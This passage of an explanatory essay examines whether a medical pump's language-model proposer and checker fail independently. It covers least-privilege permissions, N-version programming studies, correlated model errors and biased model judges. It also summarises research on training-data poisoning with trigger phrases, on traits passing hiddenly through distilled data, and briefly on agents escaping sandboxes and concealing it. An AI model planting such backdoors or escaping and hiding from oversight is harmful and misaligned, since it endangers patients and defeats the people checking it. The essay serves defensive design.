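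METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by how far the agent exceeded its permitted scope, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox, and by how much it tried to conceal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such events systematically. Ideally, METR would like independent researchers to investigate the worst cases or at least review the companies' own findings.

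Better logs would help assessors estimate how often incidents happen, and makers of medical devices already have to collect reports of problems after a product goes on sale. But a new pump has no such record yet. If it has been in use for three months in a few hospitals, and nobody has been looking for tool misuse, an assessor can conclude almost nothing from a lack of reports.

### Least privilege for an agent

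Official guidance assumes that some part of the system will fail or be fooled. *Security and Privacy Controls*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue for federal systems, includes the principle of least privilege, under which users and programs acting on their behalf should have only the access their assigned tasks require. An agent is plainly such a program. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) goes further for language models, with David C advising that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing.

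NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* recommends grouping containers with the same purpose, sensitivity and exposure to threats on one host, where they share a kernel. By that rule, a hospital shouldn't run the limit checker and an agent that reads outside letters as two containers on one machine. If they must share hardware, the maker needs a stronger boundary than the container.

Applied to the pump, the principle leads to a short list of permissions:

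- The proposer can read the records of the patient whose wristband the nurse has scanned, and loses that access when the task ends.
- It can send the checker one number.
- It can add entries to its own log but can't alter or delete them.
- It has no command line, no general file tool and no connection to the internet.

A useful way to test a list of the model's permissions is to assume that the model misuses all of them at once. Here, it could propose the worst rate the checker allows, fill the log with nonsense, and show the nurse nothing helpful. The maker can assess each outcome without estimating how likely the model is to misbehave.

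Least privilege is harder to apply when the task is open-ended. Nobody can list in advance every file that a general office assistant will need, so developers tend to grant broad access and narrow it later, if at all. Commercial tools also bundle permissions, so a file tool may offer reading and writing as a package, and a login to the records system may give access to every patient's notes instead of one patient's. The pump's maker may have to write a small intermediary program that holds the broad login and answers only narrow requests. That program must also work correctly, but unlike the model, it can be short enough to review line by line.

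## Experiments on shared training data and shared model ancestry

The common-training pump's two language models run on separate processors, but they may have learned the same mistake, so they lack what ISO 26262 calls independence. Tight permissions do not solve this problem, which researchers first measured carefully in the 1980s using programs that students had written.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

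In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Many engineers assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test that assumption.

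The researchers gave 27 students at universities in Virginia and California the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a new set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

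The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on software reliability, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently.

The counts for individual pairs can be much worse. In a million inputs, one Virginia program failed 323 times and one California program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures. The California program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed, so it would have been wrong every time it was needed as a check.

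Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson, who did not blame the specification, suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

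### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the finding. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had not followed a disciplined method, that the problem was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They believed a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. They also said their own experiment at UCLA had produced hardly any identical faults.

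In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA inputs may have been harder. They also objected to counting identical faults, because voting breaks down whenever versions fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. They found no test of independence in the UCLA study their critics cited. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

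The critics had no data to show that a better process makes the remaining faults independent, which was the point at issue, though they may well have been right that it leaves fewer faults. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, so reliability estimates that assume it may be too optimistic. The argument went on for years. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Michael Lyu had been one of the original critics.

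### AI agents write the same program

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the 1986 specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous.

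Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times, and about two-thirds of all possible groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times, a reduction of more than a thousandfold instead of threefold.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting produced less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

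### How correlation changes the numbers

Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous rates. If their misses are independent, both miss the same dangerous rate in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. More generally, if each checker misses with probability q and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0001 + 0.00495, or about 0.5%, which is 50 times the independent figure.

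| Correlation between misses | Both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in a test, doubles the rate of joint misses.

Safety engineers usually express this with a beta factor, β, the share of an item's failures that come from a cause which makes its partner fail too. For two items that each fail with probability q,

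P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If q is 1% and β is 10%, common causes make both checkers miss 0.1% of cases, and coincidence adds only 0.008%. Common causes soon dominate, so adding a second checker at this β can reduce the miss rate by at most a factor of ten, however good the checker is otherwise.

Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a scoring method for hardware that gives credit for measures such as physical separation and different designs. The resulting beta factors are between 0.5% and 10%. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a beta factor of about 50%, far above that range. The standard has no comparable method for two trained models, so the maker of the common-training pump would have to measure the beta factor.

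### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

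Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Greater accuracy can still outweigh the higher correlation, so this isn't a reason for a maker to choose worse models. If two models each improve from a 10% error rate to 1% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the rate at which both are wrong falls from 3.7% to 0.6%. However, the second model contributes less than its own accuracy suggests.

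Two more recent papers also found that different models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations concern the size of forecasting errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for two checkers, but they show that using a different supplier may do little to reduce shared errors.

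The way the pump compares its two models affects which joint errors matter. If the checker works out its own rate without seeing the proposal, ordinary code can compare the two numbers and stop when they differ, so two wrong rates do harm only if they are close together. If the checker only answers "safe" or "unsafe", every joint error gets through.

### One model as the judge of another

A checker that reads a proposal and accepts or rejects it is doing what researchers call judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of resemblance that does not simply reward accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. The usual correction is

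(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this score equals the correlation ρ between their errors. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence in each option.

They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias, which they attribute to judges marking wrong answers as correct when they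 would have made the same mistake.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. That comparison used only multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that their results on judging are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

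### A few planted documents

Shared data can also contain a deliberate fault. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the text a developer will use to train a model. Earlier work assumed the attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, so larger models with more training data seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Documents planted in the training data taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The attack needed about the same number of documents at every model size. It worked on all the models with 250 documents but did not work with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker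 who needed to plant 0.1% of the text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how the planted text had been mixed in.

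If two developers collect text from the same websites, the same few hundred documents could reach both the proposer and the checker. Souly and colleagues did not test such a pair. Gibberish would be harmless in the pump, because ordinary code rejects anything that is not a number. A plausible but excessive dose for patients with a particular condition would be much more dangerous, and the experiments do not establish how many documents it would take to make a model produce one.

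### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. This is called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an unexpected side effect they named subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the remaining numbers. If the student came from the same base model as the teacher, it often acquired the trait.

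A toy model shows how this can happen. It has two weights, v and w, which both start at 0. Its output on the number task is v + w, and its preference for owls is w. The developer makes a teacher by raising w to 1 in a copy, which also raises the copy's output on the number task to 1. The developer then trains a student with the original weights to match only the teacher's output on the number task. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student then matches the teacher on the number task and has half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a model with a different internal layout, where the output is v − w, the same training would push w down to −0.5.

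Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for models with the same starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the student's first training step, so experiments are needed to determine whether the trait survives full training.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in a Qwen model. In the most extreme case, a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than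 guessing. Someone who inspected that training data would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

The conditions for the effect are less clear. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small addition to the weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in its training, but in only 13% without them.

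Four months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get the effect when training all the weights of a small model called Pythia, as reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They also tested how much of the effect remains when teacher and student have less in common. They counted the students that were more likely than any student in a control group to name the teacher's favourite animal.

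| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A different base model therefore weakens the effect considerably in this setting but does not eliminate it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because the signal in the teacher's text depends partly on internal features specific to each model. However, a different base reduced the effect much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just from its finished text. In 13 of 30 pairs trained this way, the student picked up more from a teacher with a different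 base than from one with the same base.

Most of this research is about small models' preferences for particular animals. None of it shows that one dosing model would pass a blind spot about kidney failure to another. But a pump maker has little to gain from taking the risk, and can avoid the most obvious route for passing on a blind spot by never training the checker on the proposer's output.

### Making the proposer and checker less alike

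Separate training data is the natural remedy for errors in a particular set of records. If one hospital's clerical error multiplied certain doses by ten, the maker can fine-tune the checker on another hospital's records. This does not help with an error in a textbook that was in both models' original training data. It also does not help with questions that are simply hard, as the students in Virginia and California showed.

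Using a different base model changes the original training as well, and was the most effective change in the programming experiments. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a different supplier's name is weak evidence of independence, because suppliers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that a measure of diversity predicted joint failures only modestly, partly because existing models differ so little.

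Data provenance records can expose some of these connections by showing that two models share a source. For each model, the pump maker would list the base model, the sources of the training data, and any other model that generated part of that data. With subliminal learning, knowing which model generated the data may be more useful than reading the data. But pump makers depend on what suppliers disclose, and few could find out everything that went into a commercial model, so models with no shared entry aren't necessarily independent.

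A rule-based checker shares no training with the proposer. Code that compares a rate with a limit of 5 milligrams an hour is not trained on hospital records, so planted documents and inherited traits cannot affect it. The checker can still share an error with the proposer if the person who set the limit relied on the same faulty records, so a pharmacist should set the limit from an independent reference.

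The rule can't detect that 4 milligrams is too much for the patient with failing kidneys, but a learned checker might. The maker could put the checker before the rule and keep the rule as the last step before the motor, so that the checker could add a rejection but never override one. The checker would have a different base model, read kidney results directly from the laboratory, and calculate its own rate before the software compared the two rates. If the checker failed, the patient would have the same protection as in the two-computer pump.

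### Testing one particular pair

Published averages give a pump maker a reason to doubt that its two models fail independently, but pairs differ too much for an average to serve as the beta factor for those two models. In the 1986 experiment, one pair of programs failed together 323 times when 0.3 would be expected if failures were independent, while another pair failed together 15 times when 11 would be expected. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A few other pairs agreed less often than expected by chance.

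The maker can test its own proposer and checker by running the proposer on many realistic cases, having experts pick out the dangerous proposals, and counting how many of these the checker accepts. If the checker rejects all of 299 dangerous proposals, the maker can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such proposals. If the proposer makes a dangerous proposal in 1% of cases, collecting 299 takes about 30,000 cases. The proposals have to be the proposer's real mistakes, because the checker might catch every overdose a tester invents and still miss the errors it shares with the proposer.

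Such a test covers accidental errors in cases like those in the sample. It would probably miss a planted fault, because the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned behaved normally until the trigger appeared in their input. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends repeating the measurement whenever a supplier updates a model, since the correlation may change even if each model's accuracy does not.

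Experiments cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems require.
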